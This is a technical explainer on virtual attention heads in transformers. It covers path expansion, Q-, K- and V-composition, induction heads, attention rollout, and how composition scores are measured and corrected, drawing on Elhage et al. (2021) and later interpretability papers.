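# Virtual attention heads in transformer circuits

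## What is a virtual attention head?

A virtual attention head is the combined effect of two or more attention heads in a transformer, when a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. Transformers are the neural networks behind modern language models, and attention heads are the parts that copy information from one place in a text to another. Suppose one head copies information from each word to the next, and a head in a later layer does the same. In the phrase "old red barn", the first head copies some information about "old" to the position of "red", and the second head copies it from there to "barn". Together, the two heads act like a single head that copies information two words ahead. This head is called virtual because it doesn't exist as a separate part of the model.

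*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) introduced the term "virtual attention head" in its study of very small transformers. The definition is a short piece of matrix algebra that depends on how a transformer stores information and how an attention head moves it.

### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test case, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which in the small version of GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. GPT-2 adds a second vector to this one to encode the token's position.

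This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is simply a sum:

$$x^{n} = x^{0} + (\text{the outputs of all layers up to } n)$$

Each token position has its own stream. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, which is shorthand for multiplying by one matrix on the way in and another on the way out. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

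Each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position, and attention layers as moving and processing it between positions. An MLP layer expands the 768 numbers at each position to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to 768. It uses the same weights at every position but processes each position separately, so information can travel between positions only through an attention head.

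Before each layer reads the stream, layer normalization rescales the vector. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, splits it into four operations: subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, multiply by learned weights, and add a learned offset. Only the division is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues fold the other three into the neighbouring weight matrices and treat the division as a scaling factor that varies from input to input. The algebra of heads still holds, but routes through different layers have different scaling factors, so it is hard to compare the strength of two virtual heads whose members sit in different layers.

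### One head as two operations

The usual description of a head has three steps. The head first computes a value vector at every position $j$, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then takes a weighted average of those vectors for each destination position $i$, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product, $W_O r_i$, to the stream at position $i$. Since every step is a multiplication, they collapse into one line:

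$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

There are two objects here and they do separate jobs. The attention pattern $A$ is a table of weights that fixes how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$. Its rows sum to one. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, fixes what happens to a vector on its way from source to destination. Nanda gives the example of a "previous token head" that puts a weight of 0.8 on the token before and 0.2 on the current one. At "barn" such a head would write

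$$0.8\, W_{OV}\, x_{\text{red}} + 0.2\, W_{OV}\, x_{\text{barn}}$$

Elhage and colleagues write the whole head as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV}) \cdot x$. Here the tensor product $\otimes$ means that $A$ acts across positions while $W_{OV}$ acts on the vector at each position. Applying them in either order gives the same result.

In GPT-2 small, $W_V$ reduces 768 numbers to 64 and $W_O$ expands them back to 768. The OV matrix is therefore 768 × 768 but has a rank of at most 64, so a head can carry only a small part of what is in the residual stream.

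The pattern $A$ comes from two further matrices. Each position gets a query vector, $W_Q x_i$, which loosely represents what that position is looking for, and a key vector, $W_K x_j$, which loosely represents what it has to offer. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score for that pair of positions. Written for all pairs at once:

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x)$$

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its total. Before this step, models like GPT-2 use a mask to remove every score that points to a later position, so information can only move forward through the text. Queries and keys appear only as a product, so their weights can be combined into a single QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$. Standard implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension. The tutorial *explaining the transformer circuits framework by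 example* points out that the 2021 paper leaves this out. The omission is harmless because $W_{QK}$ can absorb a constant factor.

The separation between where a head attends and what it copies limits what a model can learn. If a single head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because "in" and "at" can only influence how much the head attends to "keep", and what the head writes when it attends to "keep" is the same in both cases. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind in trained models.

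One nonlinearity remains in the head, the softmax inside $A$. The pattern depends on the text, so a head is not a fixed linear map. But if one records the pattern for a given text and holds it constant, the rest of the head is linear. Nanda notes that a transformer made only of attention layers then becomes a single linear function. This linearity makes it possible to multiply heads together and study what the product does.

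### How heads share the stream

Textbook accounts describe the heads of one layer as a unit. They stack the heads' result vectors end to end and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one for each head, gives

$$W_O^{H} \begin{bmatrix} r^{h_1} \\ r^{h_2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^{h_i}\, r^{h_i}$$

which is just each head's own output, added up. The two versions are identical, and the stacked one is popular because it runs faster on a computer. The version with the sum makes something else plain, though. All 12 heads in a layer read the same stream, and none of them receives anything the others write in that layer. A chain of heads needs at least two layers.

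If a component in one layer writes to the residual stream through an output matrix $W_O^{1}$ and a component in a later layer reads from it through an input matrix $W_I^{2}$, the product $W_I^{2} W_O^{1}$ describes the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The model's files don't include them, but anyone can compute them from the stored matrices for any pair of layers, however far apart. If the product is close to zero, the later component reads very little of what the earlier one wrote.

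An attention head has three input matrices, so an earlier head can influence its queries, keys or values. The paper calls these Q-, K- and V-composition, and only V-composition produces a virtual attention head. When a head $h_2$ reads the output of an earlier head $h_1$ through its values, the model's output includes a term with the same form as an ordinary head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$.

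Elhage and colleagues stress that heads can easily avoid connecting in this way. A head that works with 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream has plenty of room to write where a given later head does not read. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, agrees that most pairs could avoid interacting, but notes that in most models the number of heads times their size roughly equals the width of the stream (12 × 64 = 768 in GPT-2 small). If each head makes a sizeable contribution to its own subspace, then a fair number of heads in one layer must interact with heads in the layer before. This argument makes some composition likely, but it doesn't show which pairs compose, or whether they do so through values rather than queries or keys.

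Studying these products is more practical than reading the stream directly, because the stream carries many overlapping signals at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of them have to communicate through the stream with about as many neurons in later layers. Virtual weights isolate the connection between one component that writes to the stream and one that reads from it.

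### The 2021 paper and its predecessor

The AI company Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on 22 December 2021. The paper is a work of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer a trained network into steps a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. The researchers hoped that this would eventually help explain and anticipate safety problems in large models. They started with models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3 had 96 layers and alternated attention with MLPs. Most of their models had 12 heads per layer, with 64 dimensions per head.

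*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* omits MLP layers both to simplify the analysis and because there had been much less progress in understanding them, a gap it calls a major weakness. Each MLP layer contains a nonlinear function, so one cannot multiply matrices straight through it as one can with attention heads. Virtual heads are still well defined in full-sized transformers such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, because each head's output stays in the residual stream as a separate term in the sum, which connects it directly to later heads. But a standard transformer has about two thirds of its parameters in MLP layers, and many heads also exchange information with those layers, so an account that covers only heads and their products will leave out most of what the model does.

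The authors did not claim the mathematics as new. They wrote that others had noted most of it before, implicitly or explicitly, and they named one striking case. Nine months earlier, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, had shown that the output of a network built from attention layers is a sum over paths:

$$\text{SAN}(X) = \sum_{\text{path}} P_{\text{path}}\; X\; W_{\text{path}} + \mathbf{1}b^{T}$$

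SAN stands for "self-attention network", and in each layer a path either goes through one head or skips the layer. $P_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the attention patterns along the path, and $W_{\text{path}}$ is the product of the corresponding value and output matrices. $W_{\text{path}}$ is on the right because Dong and colleagues store tokens as rows. The last term collects the biases. The term for a path that goes through two heads and skips every other layer is what Elhage and colleagues would call a virtual attention head.

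Dong and colleagues used the formula for a different purpose, to prove that attention alone destroys information. In a deep stack of attention layers with no MLPs and no skip connections (the additions that create the residual stream), the vectors at all positions converge on one another at a doubly exponential rate with depth. Skip connections prevent this collapse by supplying short paths. The proof only required a bound on how much variation between positions each path could preserve, so Dong and colleagues didn't need to examine what a particular path computed. Elhage and colleagues used the same sum to study that question, and described their contribution as applying this kind of reasoning to interpretability.

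### Competing uses of the term

In the 2021 paper, "virtual attention head" always refers to V-composition, and some later work uses the term the same way. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) lists the three kinds of composition and applies the name only to V-composition, which changes what a head moves.

Other authors use the term more loosely. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, an online explainer, describes heads that redirect other heads and heads that pass content along, then applies the term to "chained routes" in general. Taylor builds a "virtual induction head" from two heads joined by K-composition. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it, and in Taylor's construction the first head helps the second find the right place. Under the narrow definition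 that pair is not a virtual head, since the first head affects where the second attends. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) allows the second head to be "in a deeper layer or the same layer". The same-layer case can't occur in a standard transformer, where the heads of a layer run in parallel.

The rest of this report uses the narrow sense because it is more useful. A chain through values has its own attention pattern and OV matrix, so we can study it like any other head. A chain through queries or keys gives a head a better-informed attention pattern, which is already called "composition".

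*Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name but proposes an unrelated architecture, which saves memory when a model handles long texts. A model that generates text has to store keys and values for all the tokens so far, so using fewer key-value heads reduces the amount it stores. The architecture keeps only two key-value heads, halves the number of query heads, and uses small learned matrices to expand the remaining queries into a larger set. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 8 physical query heads become 16 "virtual" ones. All 16 are in the same layer, and after training one can fold the extra matrices into the ordinary query weights.

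## How do heads combine, and why does only V-composition make a virtual head?

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) derives a separate product of weights for each of Q-, K- and V-composition from the attention equations. In the table below, $h_1$ is the earlier head and $h_2$ is the later one.

| Kind | Matrix that reads $h_1$'s output | Product of weights | What $h_1$ changes |
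|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_Q^{h_2}$ | $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^{T}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | what $h_2$ looks for |
| K-composition | $W_K^{h_2}$ | $W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | which positions match |
| V-composition | $W_V^{h_2}$ | $W_{OV}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}$ | what $h_2$ moves |

A pair of heads can compose in several ways at once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* gives an example from a model with two layers and one head per layer, trained to name whichever of two people a sequence mentions only once. Subtracting the first head's output from only the second head's query input cut accuracy by about 100%, compared with about 93% for only the value input and 27% for only the key input.

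### Expanding a two-layer model

The virtual head comes from multiplying out the equation for a whole model. Take a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and ignore layer normalization for now. Each layer leaves the stream as it was and adds the output of its heads, so it multiplies the stream by $\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$, where $\text{Id}$ is the identity. If $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ the matrix that produces the logits, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the sets of heads in the two layers, then the model is a product of four factors, applied from right to left:

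$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2 \in H_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1 \in H_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

The two middle factors multiply out in the same way as $(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$. The only extra rule is that tensor products multiply side by side, $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$, so patterns multiply with patterns and weights with weights. The result is a sum with one term for each route from input to output:

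$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+ \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E) \;+ \sum_{h_2 \in H_2}\sum_{h_1 \in H_1} (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$$

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The first term is the direct path, on which a token's embedding goes to the logits without passing through any head. It moves nothing between positions, so it can only help predict the next token from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". The middle sum contains the routes through one head, of which there are 24 in a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer. The last sum contains the 144 routes through a head in each layer, which are the virtual attention heads.

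Put next to each other, the last two kinds of term have the same form: a matrix that mixes positions, then $\otimes$, then a matrix that acts on the vector at each position. The product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ also qualifies as an attention pattern. Its entries can't be negative, since it only multiplies and adds numbers that aren't. It never looks ahead in the text, because neither of its factors does. And each of its rows sums to one:

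$$\sum_j (A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{ij} = \sum_k A^{h_2}_{ik} \sum_j A^{h_1}_{kj} = \sum_k A^{h_2}_{ik} = 1$$

Elhage and colleagues write the combined head as $h_2 \circ h_1$. A third layer would add another factor to the product, and some of the new terms would be virtual heads that combine three attention heads.

### A worked example: two tokens back

Suppose both heads put a weight of 0.8 on the previous token and 0.2 on the present one. The first token of a text has no predecessor, so it puts all its weight on itself. For the three tokens "old red barn", the composed pattern is

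$$A^{h_2}A^{h_1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.96 & 0.04 & 0 \\ 0.64 & 0.32 & 0.04 \end{bmatrix}$$

The bottom row shows the virtual head's attention from "barn". It puts 0.64 on "old", two tokens back, because both heads must attend one token back and $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. It puts 0.32 on "red", because information can get from "red" to "barn" in two ways. Either the first head keeps it at "red" and the second moves it to "barn", or the first head moves it to "barn" and the second keeps it there. Each route contributes 0.16. The remaining 0.04 is on "barn" itself. The virtual head therefore adds to the stream at "barn"

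$$W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\,(0.64\,x_{\text{old}} + 0.32\,x_{\text{red}} + 0.04\,x_{\text{barn}})$$

If the product of the OV matrices is zero, the virtual head does nothing, whatever its pattern.

Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back. They suggested that virtual heads may already supply whatever predictive value the token two back has. This is a guess, and other explanations are possible. For example, that token may not be useful enough to justify its own head.

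The example also shows that attention patterns are easy to misread. In the second head's own pattern, "barn" attends mostly to "red", but some of the information the head moves from the "red" position is about "old".

### Attention rollout

Researchers had noticed this problem before 2021, and one response was to multiply attention patterns across layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced a method called attention rollout. It averages the patterns of all heads in a layer into one matrix $W_{\text{att}}$, mixes that equally with the identity to allow for the skip connection, and multiplies the results from layer to layer. For two layers this gives

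$$\left(\tfrac12 W_{\text{att}}^{2} + \tfrac12 \text{Id}\right)\left(\tfrac12 W_{\text{att}}^{1} + \tfrac12 \text{Id}\right) = \tfrac14\left(\text{Id} + W_{\text{att}}^{1} + W_{\text{att}}^{2} + W_{\text{att}}^{2}W_{\text{att}}^{1}\right)$$

where the superscripts number the layers. These are the same routes as in path expansion, but without any OV matrices. With the two heads above as the only heads in their layers, rollout would assign "barn" 0.16 from "old", 0.48 from "red" and 0.36 from itself. It would assign those numbers even if the second head couldn't read a thing the first one wrote.

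Rollout leaves out the weights, but it still tracked the importance of input tokens better than one layer's attention did. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, and estimated each input token's importance by blanking it out. Across 2,000 test sentences, the last layer's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with those estimates, compared with 0.71 for rollout. They also tested a pretrained sentiment classifier against a gradient-based measure of importance, and there both methods did badly (0.09 and 0.13). They warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. They also noted that a causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, biases rollout towards the start of the text unless one corrects for it.

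Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" to refer to the rollout matrix rather than to how the model's hidden states actually evolve. A virtual head is more exact because it keeps the heads separate and includes what each one does to the information it moves.

### Why queries and keys don't reduce this way

Q- and K-composition don't appear as separate terms in the expansion above. Their whole effect is hidden inside $A^{h_2}$. To see it, write the stream that the second layer reads as $x + o$, where $x$ is the embedded text and $o$ is everything the first layer's heads added. The attention scores of a second-layer head then split into four parts:

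$$(x+o)^T W_{QK}\,(x+o) = x^T W_{QK}\,x + o^T W_{QK}\,x + x^T W_{QK}\,o + o^T W_{QK}\,o$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues identify the second part with Q-composition, since the first layer's output is on the query side, and the third part with K-composition. In the last part, that output is on both the query and key sides. The scores can be expanded into paths just as the logits can.

But the scores still go through softmax, which doesn't turn a sum of scores into a sum of patterns. If a head attends over two positions with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. If K-composition then adds 3 to the score of one position, its weight rises to about 0.95. If the embeddings alone had already put that position ahead by 3, the same addition would raise its weight from about 0.95 to just under 1. The earlier head adds the same amount to the score in both cases, but its effect on the pattern is about ten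 times larger in the first. No fixed part of $A^{h_2}$ can therefore be attributed to $h_1$ and treated as a separate head.

V-composition avoids this problem because values enter after the softmax. Taylor treats each layer as a unit and counts ten terms in a two-layer model. Two are the embedding and the first layer's output. The other eight come from the second layer, whose queries, keys and values can each read from either the embedding or the first layer. Taylor adds that this ten-way split is not strictly correct, because the softmax doesn't act on each term independently. The path expansion of the logits is exact for a model without layer normalization, because it doesn't split the attention patterns into terms.

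### Induction heads and the causal mask

The best-known example of K-composition is the induction head. Taylor illustrates its job with the text "The quick brown fox […] the quick brown", where the model should predict "fox". It takes two heads:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about "brown" to the position of "fox".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "brown" forms a query that matches information about "brown". The key at "fox" now contains that information, so the head attends to "fox".
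3. The induction head reads the value at "fox", which carries information about "fox" itself, and its OV matrix raises the logit of that token.

Elhage and colleagues found that when there is no earlier match, the head attends to the first token in the text and does nothing. The mechanism also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it doesn't depend on familiar phrases.

The information about "fox" reaches the prediction through only one head, so an induction head isn't a virtual head. In the path expansion, that information belongs to the single-head term $A^{h_2} \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_E)$, and the previous-token head helps determine $A^{h_2}$. Q-composition can produce the same behavior if the residual stream contains position embeddings. The first head can then attend to the earlier "brown" and copy its position to the second "brown", and the second head's query can match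 the position after the earlier one.

Could V-composition do it instead? The obvious attempt is a chain in which $h_2$ finds the earlier "brown" and $h_1$ has already brought "fox" there. But "fox" comes after "brown", and the causal mask forbids $h_1$ to move information backwards in the text. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, state this as a property of the composed pattern. If the earlier match is at position $i$ and the current token is at position $j$, then

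$$(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})_{j,\,i+1} = \sum_{k=i+1}^{j} A^{h_2}_{jk}\,A^{h_1}_{k,\,i+1}$$

The sum over the intermediate position $k$ starts at $i+1$, so it excludes the matching position $i$. A virtual head can only reach positions at or before its intermediate position. It can still pick up "fox" from "fox" itself or from a later position, but then $h_2$ must have some other way of determining where to attend.

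Xu and colleagues argue that for an ordinary transformer to perform induction, every token has to store information about the token before it, which takes up room in the residual stream even when that information doesn't help predict what comes next. Their alternative, KV shifting attention, lets each head mix the key at a position with the key at the previous position, and do the same with values, using four extra learned numbers per head. A head that takes its keys entirely from the previous position and its values from the current one can match "brown" and read "fox" in a single layer. In a test on random sequences with repeated tokens, a standard one-layer model struggled to learn induction, while a standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with KV shifting both learned it perfectly.

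### How many there are, and why they might matter

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, in 12 layers of 12. The members of a virtual head come from different layers, so there are 66 choices of layers for a pair and 144 choices of heads within those layers, which makes 9,504 pairs. For triples, there are 220 choices of layers and 1,728 choices of heads, which makes 380,160. To count chains of every length, we can treat the skip connection as an additional "identity head" in each layer, an idea that Elhage and colleagues mention. A path then has 13 options at each of 12 layers, so there are $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion.

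Taylor points out that an expansion of this size is useful only if a few terms, preferably ones with few heads, account for most of the model's output. Whether they do has to be tested empirically.

One reason Elhage and colleagues were interested in virtual heads was that composition can produce attention patterns that would be hard for a single head to learn. Some heads attend to grammatical landmarks, such as the start of the current clause or the subject of the sentence. If one head moves information about a clause's subject to a later position in that clause, and another head attends to that position from the next clause, together they attend to the subject of the previous clause.

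The other reason was capacity. An ordinary head has one attention pattern and, in GPT-2 small, 64 dimensions for carrying information. That may be more than a model needs for a small task, such as tracking whether a text is in the past or present tense, or in the first or third person. Virtual heads provide many more attention patterns without adding parameters. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples grows with the cube.

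The algebra supports the idea that virtual heads suit small jobs. Written out in full, the OV matrix of a pair is

$$W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1} = W_O^{h_2}\,\big(W_V^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}\big)\,W_V^{h_1}$$

The matrix in brackets is only 64 × 64 in GPT-2 small, so the rank of the product can't exceed 64, the dimension of one head, and it can be far lower. If the second head reads only one of the directions the first head writes, the rank is 1 and the virtual head carries a single number from each position, which might be enough to convey tense.

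However, 9,504 virtual heads are worth much less than 9,504 real ones. Each head in GPT-2 small belongs to 132 pairs, so training can't change the weights of one pair without affecting others. A change that improves one pair may make others worse. Elhage and colleagues say only that the extra room exists "in theory".

### Limits of the algebra

Like any head, a virtual head has a fixed OV matrix but an attention pattern that depends on the text. This hardly matters for two previous-token heads, whose patterns are much the same on any text, but the pattern of a head that attends to the subject of a clause changes from sentence to sentence. A large OV product means that the second head can pass on what the first one writes, but it does so on a given text only if it attends to the positions where the first head wrote something.

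The second head's attention pattern may also depend on the first head, through Q- or K-composition. Deleting the first head would then remove the virtual head and also change where the second head attends. Researchers isolate V-composition by holding the attention patterns fixed.

Layer normalization complicates the virtual head's pattern. Let the diagonal matrices $S_1$ and $S_2$ hold its scaling factors at each position for the layers of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The effective pattern is then $A^{h_2} S_2 A^{h_1} S_1$, whose rows no longer sum to one. The scaling factors depend on everything in the stream, including the output of heads outside the chain, but researchers can hold these factors fixed along with the attention patterns.

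MLP layers impose a stricter limit. As *explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* shows, when an MLP follows a head, its nonlinear function splits the chain of weights into two matrices, one from the tokens through the head to the MLP's neurons and another from the neurons to the logits. Likewise, if one head's output reaches a later head only after an MLP layer has transformed it, the two heads still work together, but no product of their matrices describes their combined effect.

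A virtual head can begin or end at an MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues note that the same expansion applies between any two points separated only by attention layers and skip connections, so a virtual head can carry the output of one MLP layer to the neurons of another at a different token position.

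## How is their importance measured, and what do small models show?

Researchers can test whether a model's virtual attention heads matter in two ways. They can calculate from the weights how much of an earlier head's output a later head can read, or they can remove the virtual heads from a running model and see how much worse its predictions get. Elhage and colleagues did both with a small two-layer model that had no MLP layers.

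### Composition scores

A composition score compares the size of a product of two matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. The measure of size is the Frobenius norm, $\|M\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two matrices $X$ and $Y$, the score is

$$\frac{\|XY\|_F}{\|X\|_F\,\|Y\|_F}$$

In all three scores, $Y$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For Q-composition, $X$ is the transpose of the later head's QK matrix, $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^{T}$. For K-composition, $X$ is the QK matrix without the transpose, $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and for V-composition, $X$ is the later head's OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}$.

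The numerator of the V score is the size of the virtual head's OV matrix. Because of the denominator, doubling all of a head's weights doesn't change its scores. A score is 0 if the later head reads nothing the earlier one writes, and it can't exceed 1.

Even unrelated heads score above 0, because two random directions in the residual stream overlap slightly. In a stream with $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between them averages $1/d$, and so does the squared score of two randomly oriented matrices, whatever their rank. With 768 dimensions, a typical chance score is therefore $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimated this baseline from random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it, so a positive result means more composition than expected by chance.

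If the first head in a pair writes to exactly the 64 dimensions that the second head reads, and both heads treat all 64 equally, their score is only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. A pair can score 1 only if each head's matrix has rank 1 and the two directions match. The same score can therefore come from a slight overlap in many directions or a strong overlap in a few.

### The 2021 measurement and its correction

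In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues reported significant K-composition and no significant Q- or V-composition. All the K-composition was between a single first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token, and second-layer induction heads. Most other pairs of heads scored well below the random baseline. The researchers concluded that most heads in the model worked alone. They speculated that induction heads were the only kind of composition useful enough to displace some of these independent heads during training.

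The diagram behind this result was wrong. In a correction to the paper, Chris Olah, one of its authors, traced the error to a library for multiplying low-rank matrices quickly. For some calculations one can move the first matrix in a product to the end without changing the answer, which may replace a huge matrix with a 64 × 64 one. This works for the trace, since $\text{Tr}(AB) = \text{Tr}(BA)$, and for the nonzero eigenvalues. The library did the same for the Frobenius norm, where it doesn't work. A small example shows why:

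$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both products have a trace of 0 and no nonzero eigenvalues, but $AB$ has a norm of 0 and $BA$ has a norm of 1.

For V-composition, the code should have computed the norm of $W_O^{h_2}W_V^{h_2}W_O^{h_1}W_V^{h_1}$. Moving matrices from the front to the back puts $W_V^{h_1}$ directly before $W_O^{h_2}$, which connects the later head's output to the earlier head's values, a route information never takes in a transformer. If that connection were zero, the faulty score would be zero too, however strongly the heads composed in the right direction. The original diagram was therefore poor evidence that V-composition was absent.

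For K-composition, the faulty score was large when the later head's queries used the same kind of information that the earlier head copied. Induction heads meet this condition because they match the current token against copied information about earlier tokens. Olah notes that the bug therefore highlighted induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition.

The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, and it shows more composition than the original did. Most notably, two induction heads also read from another first-layer head, whose attention is spread over the last several tokens. Olah doesn't mention any new V-composition.

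### Can scores computed from weights be trusted?

Even when computed without bugs, composition scores have a mixed record. In their favour, they can reveal a circuit while it is still forming. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained another two-layer model without MLP layers, with about 3 million parameters, and tracked its K-composition scores. The heads that would later perform induction began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, but the second-layer heads only started to behave like induction heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

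Yamagiwa and colleagues got a less clear result from a third two-layer model. They expected two previous-token heads to each have a high K-composition score with the strongest induction head, but only one did, and many unrelated pairs also scored fairly high. They attribute such problems to the directions that a head amplifies most, which dominate the score even if the two heads share little else. Scores also changed substantially when they simplified the weights in preprocessing.

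Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures only how much two subspaces overlap, regardless of how strongly a head uses each direction. It ranges from 0 to 64 for heads with 64 dimensions. In the two-layer model, it identified both of the expected pairs.

The projection kernel was less successful for V-composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested several measures on GPT-2 small by checking whether high-scoring pairs contained heads with known roles in one task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel reached 0.45 for both Q- and K-composition but 0.29 for V-composition, compared with 0.22 for the composition score. Two general measures of matrix similarity did better on V-composition, at 0.41 and 0.43. The test may underrate any of these measures, because it counts a pair as a mistake if its heads have no known role in that task, even if they do compose.

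The task was indirect object identification (IOI), a common test case in interpretability research. The model receives a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom got home, Tom handed the keys to" and has to continue it with "Anna". To do so, it must find the name that appears only once and copy it to the end. Researchers had already identified the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this, so the task provides pairs of heads that are known to interact.

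Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that these pairs did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. The signal became much clearer when they used singular value decomposition to split the earlier head's OV matrix into 64 rank-1 parts and scored each part separately. One head that detects repeated names composes through values with several later heads, and two of its 64 parts accounted for far more of this composition than any others. For a different group of heads, which compose through queries, deleting the highest-scoring part usually weakened the effect on the later head's attention by 7–14%. Once they knew which parts to look for, Merullo and colleagues could recover almost the whole IOI circuit from the weights alone.

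Splitting helps because the square of the full score is a weighted average of the squares of the 64 separate scores, so a single strong connection gets diluted. If all 64 parts have equal weight, and 63 score 0.036, the level expected by chance, while one scores 0.10, the full score is only 0.038. This dilution is a particular problem for virtual heads, because the small jobs Elhage and colleagues had in mind for them, such as conveying tense, might need only one or two directions. A low V score for a pair of whole heads therefore doesn't rule out a virtual head of this kind.

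A high score can also mislead, because a strong connection may do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a close approximation built from more interpretable units, called features, then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits to get about 331 million virtual weights. Because these connections all share a stream of only 256 dimensions, some exist only as side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

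Their clearest example involves the token "IN", which occurs in capitalized words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". On the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest virtual weight raises the score of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness and helpfulness of virtual weights. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the model's loss, or average prediction error. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude, so size alone was not a reliable guide to which weights mattered. The largest weights still made sense in some cases, such as for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where they promoted the pieces that make up Chinese characters.

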